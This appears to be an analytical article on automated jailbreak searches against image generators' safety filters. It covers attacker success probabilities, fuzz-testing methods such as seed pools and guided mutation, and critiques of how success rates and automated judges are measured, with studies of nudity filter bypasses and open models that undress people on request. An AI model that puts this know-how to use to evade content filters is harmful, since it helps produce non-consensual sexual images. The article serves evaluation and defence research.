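| 5% | 20 | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 18% | 299 |

A company can run the same calculation backwards. To keep someone with 20 tries below a 5% chance of success, it has to get the chance per try below about 0.26%, or one in 390. A filter that stops 95% of individual tries leaves a 5% chance per try, which is about 20 times too high.

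Money would not be much of an obstacle at these rates. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* puts the typical cost of a picture from OpenAI's gpt-image-2 at $0.04 to $0.35. If OpenAI charged for every query, 20 queries would cost $0.80 to $7, and 59 would cost at most about $21. The 100,000 queries that Suya and colleagues allowed in their experiment would cost $4,000 to $35,000, so methods that need that many are impractical for most people who want a picture. Suya and colleagues point out that rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion also restrict the number of queries.

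### Why real tries are not independent

The formula is a useful baseline, but real searches break its main assumption in several ways. For one, some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed with probability 10% per try and the other half never succeed. The average is still 5% per try, but the chance of success within 20 tries is only 44%, compared with 64% under the formula. That chance can't rise above 50%, however many tries the attacker makes.

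In this example, after 20 failed tries, the request has an 89% chance of being in the impossible half, and the next try's chance of success has fallen from 5% to about 1%. A sensible attacker would have given up or changed the request by then.

Tries are also linked when an attacker sends the same prompt again. If a text check gives fixed verdicts and has blocked the prompt once, it will block it every time, so 20 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. If the prompt passes, the picture changes with the seed, and the image check may block some versions and miss others, so repeating the prompt can get a picture through.

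An automated search can also do better than the formula predicts, because it uses earlier results to choose later prompts. Its chance of success may start near zero and rise as the search continues. The company can lower that chance by changing its filters or closing the account. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate a real search's chance of success, and finding out which requires measurement.

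### Why not use a model without filters?

Someone determined to make abusive pictures can avoid OpenAI's and Google's safeguards by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. People who run such a model on their own computer decide whether to install a filter, and NIST notes that they can also retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. On this view, jailbreak research concerns safeguards that a determined person doesn't need to break.

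The best recent evidence for the objection comes from AI Forensics, the non-profit that had studied Grok. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), published on 28 July, examined Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The site's Spaces are web pages where visitors can try a model without installing anything. On 25 June the researchers took the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by default and identified the models behind them. They gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a person and asked it once, without disguising the request, to undress that person.

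Seven of the top nine models complied with a blunt request, with no need for a jailbreak, as with Grok. The sample is small, and a single request doesn't show how reliably a model complies or refuses. But these were the models behind the Spaces that a visitor would see first, and most of them had no effective safeguard against such a request.

AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, which recorded requests but never produced a picture. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that these collected more than 1,000 prompts in seven days. AI Forensics classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases. According to a US senator's letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress, nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor, which would be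 around 50 per 1,000 prompts. People who get no picture may well try again, so the prompts could have come from far fewer than 1,000 people. Even so, demand was clear, and most of these visitors evidently didn't expect to need a jailbreak.

Published weights are also hard to withdraw. Under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied thousands of downloadable model variants on both sites to find out how accessible the tools for making deepfakes of identifiable people had become.

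Filters on commercial services still matter, even though the objection is right that they won't stop everyone. A service built into a popular app can reach people who would never look for a model-sharing site, and the Grok case showed how quickly misuse can then grow. Commercial models are also often better than the free ones, and a model that keeps more of the original photograph when it edits, as OpenAI claims ChatGPT Images 2.5 does, would presumably make a more convincing fake if its filters failed. The convenience of commercial services is a weaker argument than it used to be, however, because a Space also runs in a browser.

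The stronger reply is that the operator of a hosted service can act. When OpenAI changes a filter, the change applies to all its customers at once, while someone who has downloaded a model can keep the old version for good. Hugging Face could have acted too. Visitors to its Spaces had only query access because the models ran on a server, and a filter on that server could have stopped them. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* quotes the lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, as saying that the platform left safeguards entirely to each Space's developers and that most of them added none. AI Forensics found evidence of output checks in just 3% of the Spaces it audited. In August it built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such pictures, which suggests that Hugging Face could look for the problem itself. In the letter to the company, the senator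 asked what review it applied before a Space became public.

Operators in the EU now have a legal reason to act, because the AI Act bans nudification tools and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with fines for companies of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. On 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and platforms, according to the Romanian news site Ziare's *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. Such measures can make the tools harder to find, but they don't remove models that people have already saved on their own computers.

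## How do seed pools and guided mutation find failures?

Automated searches for jailbreaks use a method from fuzz testing, which programmers have used for more than 35 years to find inputs that make software fail. The method is easier to understand in ordinary programs, where a failure usually means a crash and a test can take less than a millisecond.

### Random characters on a noisy line

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Rain caused noise on the line, which added stray characters to his commands. He expected that, but he was surprised that the characters crashed programs, including basic parts of the operating system. Miller gave the assignment that started the project to a graduate class in autumn 1988, and the University of Wisconsin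 still hosts it.

The team wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters. They fed these to 88 standard tools, such as text editors and mail programs, on seven versions of the Unix operating system. They tested only one tool on one of the versions, but on the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the tools crashed or hung. One of the faults came from a programming practice that the Internet worm, a program that spread itself between computers, had exploited as one of the ways to break in.

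Miller and colleagues used a deliberately crude oracle. A tool failed only if it crashed or ran forever, so one that finished normally passed even if its output was wrong. They could repeat any test exactly by giving fuzz the same starting number for its random characters.

### The general loop

Testing with random characters mostly finds shallow faults. A music player, for example, would reject nearly every random test before running most of its code, because random data almost never forms a valid MP3 file (Manès, Han and colleagues, *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, 2018). Many of these testing tools, called fuzzers, therefore start from valid inputs and change them slightly. A valid file with a few altered bytes can pass the early checks and still contain a value that the programmer didn't expect.

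Most of these fuzzers use some version of this loop:

```
pool = starting inputs
failures = empty list

repeat until time runs out:
    seed = choose an input from pool
    repeat a chosen number of times:
        test = mutate(seed)
        result = run the program on test
        if the oracle counts result as a failure:
            add test to failures
        else if result shows new behaviour:
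            add test to pool
```

A seed here is a stored input, not the random number that an image generator starts from. The mutations are usually simple, such as flipping single bits, adding a small number to a byte, deleting a block of the file or copying in a block from another seed. A fuzzer may make from 16 to many thousands of altered copies of one seed before choosing another, according to *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025).

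The last two lines of the loop let the search use results from tests that didn't fail. Miller's program had no equivalent, but these steps are central to American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that Michal Zalewski released in 2013. AFL inserts small pieces of code at the points where the program under test can take different paths. During each test, this code records the transitions from one block of the program to another. Programmers call this record coverage. If a test causes a transition that no earlier test caused, AFL adds the input to the pool.

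Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much of the program's internals they observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, while a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internal logic in detail, which is slow. AFL is a grey-box fuzzer, which collects a little internal information but stays fast enough to run many tests.

AFL guides the choice of seeds much more than the mutations. The *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, a description of the original tool still hosted by its successor, AFL++, calls the mutation steps "nominally blind". AFL makes nearly arbitrary changes, but it makes them to inputs that earlier results have shown to be worth changing.

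### A parser that fails on one header

Suppose a music player identifies a file's format by reading its first four bytes, the header. Each byte has 256 possible values, some of which stand for letters. The player crashes whenever it opens a file that begins with TUNE, the header of an old format, because its code for that format has a fault. It compares the header with TUNE one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch.

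There are 256 × 256 × 256 × 256 = 4,294,967,296 possible headers, and only one causes the crash. A fuzzer that guesses whole headers at random needs 4.3 billion tests on average, which takes about 50 days at 1,000 tests a second.

A fuzzer that records coverage can do this in stages. Say its starting file begins with AAAA. The fuzzer tries each value for the first byte and reaches T within 256 tests. The player doesn't crash, but it checks the second byte for the first time, so the fuzzer stores the file beginning with TAAA and works on the second byte next.

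| Best header in the pool | Letters matched | Most tests needed to match the next letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAAA | 0 | 256 |
| TAAA | 1 | 256 |
| TUAA | 2 | 256 |
| TUNA | 3 | 256 |

The whole search takes at most 1,024 tests, or about one second, because feedback lets the fuzzer settle one byte before it starts on the next. The possibilities for each byte therefore add up instead of multiplying. This advantage grows quickly with header length. An eight-byte header would take at most 2,048 tests with feedback, compared with about 18 billion billion possibilities for blind guessing.

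The seed pool makes this possible by storing TAAA. If the fuzzer detected the new behaviour but didn't keep the file, it would have to find the T again at the same time as the U.

The limit of 1,024 assumes that the fuzzer works through the bytes in order. Suppose instead that it changes one of the four bytes, chosen at random, to a random value. The chance that a test makes the one useful change is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024, so the fuzzer needs 1,024 tests per letter on average and 4,096 in total. If it also picks its seeds from the pool at random, it wastes tests on the older ones. Once the pool holds both AAAA and TAAA, for instance, half the tests start from AAAA, and no single change to AAAA can match two letters. The average rises to

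1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240.

Even this inefficient search needs about 420,000 times fewer tests than blind guessing. The interactive programming lesson *Greybox Fuzzing* demonstrates the same principle with a few lines of Python that fail only on the input "bad!".

### When partial progress leaves no trace

The example depends on the player checking one letter at a time. If it compared all four bytes at once, TUNA would take the same path through the program as AAAA. The coverage record would show nothing new until all four letters were right, so the fuzzer would again have to search among 4.3 billion possibilities. *FairFuzz* (2017) reports this difference in AFL, which registered progress on byte-by-byte comparisons but not on a single comparison of several bytes.

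*Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL for 12 hours on a small function with five possible paths, one of which required a 32-bit number to equal 42. AFL tried about 311 million inputs, equivalent to about 7% of the values a 32-bit number can take, and found only the other four paths. The paper's method, which steers inputs towards satisfying narrow checks like this one, found all five paths in 0.27 seconds with 372 inputs.

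Testers who have the program's code can remove the obstacle. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016) announced a tool that rewrites comparisons so that AFL can work out the required value, for example by splitting a long comparison into single bytes. Testers with only black-box access can't do this, and they face the same problem at every check in the program. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* that getting past a check gives a black-box fuzzer no information unless the program crashes straight away.

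The AFL whitepaper compares several kinds of feedback by running the fuzzer on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to text files. Each run started from a dummy text file.

| What the fuzzer kept | Blocks of code reached | Transitions between blocks reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting file alone, no fuzzing | 156 | 163 |
| Nothing (blind fuzzing, long run) | 228 | 265 |
| Inputs that reached a new block | 855 | 1,130 |
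| Inputs that caused a new transition | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| As above, plus large changes in how often a transition occurred | 1,765 | 2,597 |

These are the developer's own figures for one program, and the document carries a warning that it is outdated. The gap is still large, with blind fuzzing reaching only 72 blocks beyond the starting file and AFL's full method reaching 1,609. In a second test, which used simpler mutations and started from a valid list of edits, the gap was much smaller, with blind fuzzing reaching 1,101 blocks and AFL 1,452. Much of the gain from feedback in the first test probably came from turning an invalid file into something like a valid one, which a tester with a good example can supply from the start.

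The whitepaper also reports that keeping a single best input and improving it step by step was hardly better than blind fuzzing. Some features of a file format exclude one another, such as mono and stereo sound. A fuzzer that keeps only its best stereo file loses its progress on mono, whereas a pool can hold both files. Fioraldi and colleagues compared keeping whatever is new with other evolutionary methods and found that it regularly uncovered more bugs.

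### Choosing the seeds

A tester of a music player could start from millions of MP3 files, but most of them would run the same code. Suppose one file runs sections 10 and 20 of the program, another runs 20 and 30, and a third runs all three. If the third takes about as long as each of the others, Manès and colleagues suggest using it instead of the other two, because it tests more of the program in half the time. In the AFL manual, *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski advises testers to use several starting files only if they differ in function. For example, he sees no point in testing an image library with fifty different holiday photos.

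Fuzzers repeat this selection as the pool grows. *PrescientFuzz* (2024) describes the rule in AFL++ and LibAFL, two of AFL's successors. The fuzzer multiplies each input's running time by its length and sorts the pool by the result, lowest first. It then picks inputs in that order until its selection covers every part of the program that the pool has reached. The other inputs stay in the pool, but the fuzzer uses them less. The original AFL skips 99% of the unselected inputs while any selected input is still waiting for its first turn.

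Short, fast inputs let the fuzzer run more tests, and a random change to a short file is more likely to affect something important. But Manès and colleagues cite an experiment in which prioritizing the smallest seeds found fewer distinct bugs than choosing seeds at random.

### Exploring and exploiting

The fuzzer also has to choose how many tests to give each seed. It can exploit the seeds that have done well so far, or explore the others to see whether they are better. Suppose seed A has produced 3 failures in 1,000 tests and seed B none in 50. Fifty tests are too few to tell whether B is worse than A. Even if 1% of B's tests lead to a failure, more than three times A's rate so far, there is about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no failure in 50 tests.

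A black-box fuzzer has to choose seeds using only the failures it has found and the time it has spent. Manès and colleagues describe an experiment on ffmpeg, a program that converts video files, in which favouring seeds with a higher success rate produced 85% more distinct crashes over 5 million runs than choosing evenly. A later version of the method also favoured seeds that ran quickly, and allowed for the fact that a seed that has already triggered its easy faults will mostly trigger them again. It found 1.5 times as many bugs in the same time.

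Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, improved how grey-box fuzzing allocates tests among seeds. They observed that most mutated inputs follow the same few paths through a program. In their hypothetical example, 90% of altered copies of a valid image reach the code that rejects invalid images, compared with 99.999% of altered copies of an invalid one. A test that starts from the valid image is therefore 10,000 times more likely to reach other code.

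AFL often ran about 80,000 tests on a seed, which took about a minute, and ran roughly the same number each time it returned to that seed. AFLFast, a version by Böhme and colleagues, gives a new seed few tests at first and exponentially more on each return, up to a limit. It also gives fewer tests to seeds whose paths many earlier tests have taken. In 24 hours, AFLFast found three vulnerabilities that AFL missed and six others seven times faster on average than AFL. Both versions use the same mutations, so Böhme and colleagues expected AFL to find the three it missed eventually.

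It is unclear how much finely tuned rules add. Fioraldi and colleagues found that assigning the number of tests at random often worked better than AFL's default. The default may simply have been poor, since AFLFast also showed large gains over it, but the result is a reason to test complicated rules against a random one.

### Getting stuck near the starting seeds

Even a good rule for allocating tests can't help if no small change produces new behaviour. Suppose the music player's files list the number of songs at both the start and the end, and the player rejects a file if the two numbers differ. The tester's only starting file contains one song, and the player crashes on files with 200. Changing either number alone leads to the same rejection as many earlier tests, so the fuzzer discards the file and can reach the crash only by changing both numbers at once.

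If the file is 1,000 bytes long and the fuzzer changes two bytes at random, it has a 1 in 499,500 chance of picking the right pair and a 1 in 65,536 chance of then setting both to 200. Each test therefore has about one chance in 33 billion of revealing the fault. A second starting file with 200 songs would have revealed it on the first run.

Checksums cause the same difficulty in real formats. A checksum is a number calculated from the rest of the file, which lets a program detect damage. Almost any mutation makes the checksum wrong, and *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) notes that a general-purpose fuzzer has almost no chance of also correcting it. Testers can remove the check from the program, but only if they know it is there.

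A search can keep running inputs long after it has stopped finding new behaviour. Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg (2018) write in *Improving Grey-Box Fuzzing by Modeling Program Behavior* that a typical AFL run executes millions of inputs, of which only a handful show new behaviour or cause a crash. More varied starting inputs help, and so does combining parts of different seeds, which can change an input more than any single small mutation. Good feedback can also take a search far from its starting input. Böhme and colleagues mention that AFL has produced valid JPEG images from an almost empty file.

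### Why image generators are harder to test this way

The same loop can test an image service instead of a conventional program. The pool then holds prompts, and each test sends a query. But flipping bits in a sentence mostly produces nonsense, and no simple rule can recognise a prohibited picture. Published systems such as JailFuzzer use LLM agents to mutate the prompts and judge the results. The agents can reword ordinary language, but several features that make fuzzing efficient on programs are still missing.

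The most important thing a black-box search lacks is coverage, the record that fuzzers such as AFL keep of which parts of a program each input runs. Customers can't add recording code to a model that runs on someone else's server. Even the model's developer would learn little from such a record, because an image model performs largely the same operations for every prompt, only on different numbers. An outsider sees only the pictures and refusals. This is much like testing a music player that compares four bytes in one step, where the wrong guesses TUNA and AAAA produce the same result. The search can still count how often each seed succeeds, as black-box fuzzers do, but it has no counts to compare until the first success.

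Image generators also give different outputs for the same input, whereas Miller's team could replay a test and expect the same crash. Some software faults are intermittent too, for instance when they depend on which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first. This randomness makes it harder for a fuzzer to tell which inputs are better. Suppose one file crashes a program in 30% of runs and another in 10%. If the fuzzer runs each file once, there is a 66% chance that both get the same result, a 27% chance that only the first causes a crash, and a 7% chance that only the second does, which makes the worse file look better. Repeating each test gives a clearer answer but leaves fewer tests for new inputs. With an image generator, nearly every comparison between seeds has this problem.

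Failures can be rare in any fuzz testing, but most programs run fast enough for a tester to try a huge number of inputs. AFL runs 80,000 tests in about a minute. Generating that many pictures with OpenAI's image model would cost $3,200 at the lowest price quoted earlier, so a search of an image service has to be guided by far fewer results. The company may also change its filters during the search, whereas a tester's copy of a program stays the same until the tester replaces it.

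The oracle is also less reliable than in software testing, where a tester can usually reproduce a crash and trace it to a line of code, though the crash may turn out to be harmless. Crash detection does miss faults. Manès and colleagues describe programs that overwrite part of their own memory and produce a wrong answer without crashing. Testers have tools that catch many such errors as they happen, and they can write stricter oracles for particular programs. For example, Zalewski suggests giving the same input to two arithmetic libraries and reporting a failure if their answers differ.

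When the oracle judges pictures, its mistakes affect the search as well as the final count. If it misses a prohibited picture, the search may discard a prompt that worked. If it wrongly marks an acceptable picture as prohibited, a search that stores its successes as seeds will add that prompt to the pool and mutate it. The mutated prompts will probably produce similar pictures, which the same judge is likely to misjudge, so one error can lead to several apparent successes.

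## How often do automated searches succeed, and how reliable are the figures?

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, reported that JailFuzzer succeeded nearly 100% of the time against most of the filters they attached to Stable Diffusion and about 80% of the time on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. In 2026, researchers at the security company White Circle tried several other published searches on DALL·E 3 and confirmed almost no violations. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards in between, but the two teams also defined success differently.

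### What JailFuzzer counted

Dong and colleagues started with texts that described sensitive scenes. They recorded a success if the service returned a picture whose CLIPScore against the original text was above 0.26. CLIPScore compares the CLIP embeddings of a picture and a text to measure how well the two match overall, but not whether the picture breaks a policy.

Suppose a tester asks the service that bans cats for a cat on a sofa beside a lamp, and that embeddings have only three numbers, one each for cat, sofa and lamp. The text's embedding is then (1, 1, 1). A picture of a sofa and a lamp without a cat is (0, 1, 1), and its cosine similarity to the text is 2/(√3 × √2), or 0.82. A picture of a cat on a bare floor is (1, 0, 0), which scores 1/√3, or 0.58. With a threshold of 0.7, the tester would count the picture without a cat as a success and reject the one with a cat. Real embeddings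 don't have one number per object, and real scores are lower, but the same kind of error can occur.

Dong and colleagues ran into this problem. Three of the safeguards they tested steer the model towards harmless pictures instead of refusing, and those pictures can still resemble the original text. For these safeguards, the team also checked for harmful content with two detectors, NudeNet and Q16. DALL·E 3 also rewrites prompts for safety, so its 80% may include some toned-down pictures. According to XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, Google's Nano Banana Pro does something similar, which the report calls "implicit sanitization".

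The 80% isn't a success rate per query either, because JailFuzzer could try many prompts for each sensitive text. It needed about 15 queries on average to find a jailbreak for DALL·E 3. When Dong and colleagues sent the successful prompts again with new random seeds, 68% to 70% worked on DALL·E 3, but only about half worked against some of the image filters on Stable Diffusion.

### Comparing the judges with people

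Human review makes it easier to settle whether an image breaks a policy. For *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for about 1,300 generated images. RISE is White Circle's own automated search, but much of the paper concerns how to measure success. Team members labelled each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as successes. For images with repeated labels, three or four people judged each image independently, with little guidance and no examples.

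The team measured agreement between the annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The statistic κ measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. If they agree in 75% of comparisons and guessing would have given 50%, κ is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. For nudity, κ ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the service. For DALL·E 3 images, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore compared search methods only on female nudity, the category with the most reliable labels.

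They then compared several automated judges with the human labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed criteria written by the team. The others, all used as judges in earlier research, were InternVL2 (a vision-language model), Q16 and CLIP-NSFW (classifiers built on CLIP), and NudeNet (a nudity detector). People had labelled 53 of the 189 pictures in the DALL·E 3 nudity set as explicit. The last three columns below are calculated from the rounded precision and recall, so they may be off by one or two.

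| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures flagged | Correct flags | Violations missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 55 | 37 | 16 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 120 | 42 | 11 |
| Q16 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 111 | 30 | 23 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | 24 | 6 | 47 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 6 | 4 | 49 |

NudeNet and Gemini have the same precision, but NudeNet found only 4 of the 53 violations, so a search that relied on it would discard nearly all its real successes. InternVL2 found more violations than any other judge, but it flagged more than twice as many pictures as there were violations, so a success rate based on it would be more than double the true one.

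NudeNet did much better on pictures from Leonardo.ai, which RISE bypassed far more easily, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.55. It probably did worse on strict services because they had already removed the pictures that classifiers recognise easily, leaving violations that a similar classifier would also miss. A judge that works on an unprotected model may therefore fail on a well-protected service. Recall also varied between strict services, from 0.05 on Google's Nano Banana 2 to 0.24 on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The paper's introduction gives a recall of 4–8% for such services, a narrower range than in its own results.

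Some researchers instead report a judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a collection of 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, includes a judge that uses human explanations of why images are risky. This judge reached 91.8% accuracy, much better than existing detectors. But a judge that finds almost nothing can still have fairly high accuracy. On the 189 DALL·E 3 pictures, NudeNet's accuracy was about 73%, and a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 72%.

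### How far to trust the calibrated judge

Gemini had an advantage in this comparison because Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote its criteria, revised them during pilot runs, chose its threshold and also supplied the human labels. The older judges used thresholds from earlier papers, which may have defined unsafe pictures more broadly. One team might count a partly clothed figure as a violation, while another might call it borderline. Some of the false positives may therefore come from differences in definition.

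The team also compared Gemini's verdicts with those of other models. Six models agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of 582 labelled images, and their F1 scores against the team's human labels were between 0.70 and 0.79. This makes it less likely that RISE succeeded by exploiting one model's blind spots. But because the labels came from the same team, the check can't show whether outsiders would have labelled the images the same way. Some candidate models were unsuitable as judges. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to judge 242 of the images.

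Gemini's results also depended heavily on the threshold. It gave each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the team counted scores of at least 0.7 as violations. In a test on 177 pictures from DALL·E 3, 53 of them explicit, this threshold flagged about 70 pictures, including 41 of the explicit ones. A threshold of 0.8 flagged only 5, all of them explicit. The measured rate would therefore be about 39% at 0.7 and 3% at 0.8, when the true rate was 30%.

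Gemini's recall is probably lower in practice than in the test, because Kharlapenko and colleagues included extra high-scoring pictures in their main nudity set to help settle borderline cases. Unless they corrected for this, the set contains too few of the low-scoring pictures in which missed violations would be found. Suppose a search produces 1,000 pictures, 53 of them violations, and Gemini flags 50 pictures, including 34 of the violations. Its true recall is 34 out of 53, or 64%. If people label all 50 flagged pictures but only 100 of the other 950, they will find about 2 of the 19 missed violations, and the recall will appear to be 34 out of 36, or 94%.

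### From flags to a success rate

A tester who knows a judge's precision and recall can estimate the true number of violations from the number of flags. On DALL·E 3, Gemini had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.70. If a judge with those rates flags 12 of 100 pictures, about 8 of the flags are right (12 × 0.67). Those 8 are about 70% of all the violations, so the true total is about 11.5 (12 × 0.67 / 0.70).

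As in the earlier cat picture example, false flags and misses nearly cancel, but they don't for a judge like NudeNet. If it flags 1 picture in 100, the best estimate of the true total is that 1 flag times its precision (0.67) divided by its recall (0.08), or about 8. One flag more or less would change the estimate by about 8, so the correction isn't much use when recall is this low.

The correction also assumes that precision and recall stay the same across sets of pictures, but precision usually falls when violations are rarer.

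Human reviewers removed false positives, but they saw only the candidates that Gemini selected, so the human-verified rates leave out any violations Gemini missed. The rates also leave out everything the reviewers considered borderline. Both choices make White Circle's figures more conservative than most.

### One picture or three

A success rate also depends on how many pictures count as one attempt. RISE sent each prompt three times and counted the prompt as a success if any of the three pictures broke the rules. If each picture independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

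1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

The service is no weaker, but the reported rate is almost three times as high.

RISE's highest confirmed rate on DALL·E 3 was 13.33% per prompt, with three pictures from each prompt. This corresponds to about 4.7% per picture if the three pictures are independent, which they probably aren't because they come from the same prompt. The rate per picture could range from 4.4%, if every successful prompt gave just one prohibited picture, to 13.33%, if every successful prompt gave three.

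Counting any success among many pictures also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a search makes 30 queries for each target text and never produces a violation, but the judge wrongly flags 2.4% of acceptable pictures. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 pictures is

1 − 0.976³⁰ = 52%.

The researcher would then report success on about half of the texts without obtaining a single prohibited picture. A guided search can make this worse by learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

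### Earlier searches, scored again

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three earlier search methods with the kind of judges those methods normally use, then had Gemini score the same pictures.

| Method | Where it ran | Success by its usual kind of judge | Success according to Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | Open model with a lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI | Open model with a lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (7%) |
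| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%) |

The last row exaggerates the fall because its first figure counts prompts and its second counts pictures. If the three confirmed pictures came from three different prompts, the rate per prompt fell from 52% to 9% (3 out of 33), which is still a large drop. With 30 queries per prompt, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per query would be enough to produce the 52%.

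All three searches succeeded more often when they used Gemini's ratings as feedback instead of their usual judges'. Success rates rose from 0% to 13% of pictures for curiosity-driven red-teaming, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI, and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. The usual judges' errors had therefore made the searches less effective as well as misleading researchers.

White Circle also tested SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt on DALL·E 3. Their inventors had reported success rates of 96% to 100% on lightly protected open models, and White Circle's versions reached 92% to 100% on those models. On DALL·E 3 as it was in 2026, all three scored 0% according to both the methods' original judges and human reviewers, so better judging can't explain the failures.

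Two further checks gave similar results. Prompts from GhostPrompt had no success on DALL·E 3, according to Gemini. The 2,048 prompts published with another project, DREAM, succeeded 0.8% of the time on DALL·E 3 and never on GPT-Image-2.

How well an attack carries over from one system to another depends on the filter as well as the model. The team tested this by running FGPI on a single open model and changing only the filter's threshold. Gemini counted 51 pictures as violations from 1,444 queries with the lenient setting (3.5%), and 3 from 1,550 queries with the strict setting (0.2%). A success rate for Stable Diffusion or any other model therefore means little unless the researcher also describes the filter.

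Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report re-scoring JailFuzzer. They list it only in a survey of methods with published results on DALL·E 3, so its 80% rate hasn't been tested by their standard. The zeros for other methods make a similar rate on today's service seem unlikely, but they don't show how a person would have judged JailFuzzer's pictures in 2024.

The low scores may partly reflect imperfect copies of the methods. FGPI's inventors had released no code, so White Circle wrote its own version from the published description. For RPG-RT, it had the code but not the ten prompts behind the original DALL·E 3 result, so it chose 33 others. It also replaced the language model that PGJ originally used, because that model now refuses the task. White Circle calls its reproductions "best effort" and doesn't claim to have recovered each method's full performance. On open models, its versions of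 SneakyPrompt, PGJ, MACPrompt and RPG-RT came reassuringly close to the original results (RPG-RT reached 75%, compared with a reported 77%), but there is no such check for FGPI.

The services had also changed, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a test on DALL·E 3 as it was two years earlier. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that companies often patch their services against prompts that used to work. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.0 keeps the previous version's safeguards and adds more. A prompt that did work in 2024 could therefore fail in 2026 even if neither team made a mistake.

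### Confirmed rates on commercial services

White Circle's own search produced violations that people confirmed. Its first stage looked for approaches that worked, and its second reused the best of them. Each rate below is a share of prompts, with three pictures per prompt, and covers only nudity. GPT-Image-2 ran with its default moderation setting, the stricter of the two available.

| Service and stage | Queries allowed | Flagged by Gemini | Confirmed by people |
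| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL·E 3, first stage | 2,500 | 11.84% | 5.16% |
| DALL·E 3, second stage | 1,500 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2, first stage | 2,500 | 10.28% | 5.72% |
| Nano Banana 2, second stage | 1,500 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2, first stage | 2,500 | 2.32% | 1.52% |
| GPT-Image-2, second stage | 1,500 | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai, first stage | 2,500 | 46.10% | 40.1% |

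White Circle's headline figure of up to 13% is the second-stage success rate on DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three main services. It excludes the first stage, which had a lower success rate. If the team used all its queries, at three per prompt, it tested about 1,333 prompts on DALL·E 3 across the two stages, and about 110 succeeded. That is 8% overall, or one confirmed prompt for about every 36 queries. The same calculation for GPT-Image-2 gives about 2%, or one for every 138 queries.

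Kharlapenko and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. The 1,500 queries of a second stage allow at most 500 prompts. With 500 independent prompts, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 10.6% to 16.6% for DALL·E 3, 7.2% to 12.4% for Nano Banana 2, and 2.0% to 5.2% for GPT-Image-2. The data therefore indicate that GPT-Image-2 resisted this search better than the other two, but it is less clear whether Nano Banana 2 resisted it better than DALL·E 3.

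The true uncertainty is larger, because prompts that share an approach tend to succeed or fail together, and because the result of a search depends partly on chance. On an open model with a strict filter, three runs of RISE averaged 4.75%, with a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points. Another run with the same number of queries reached only 3.67%.

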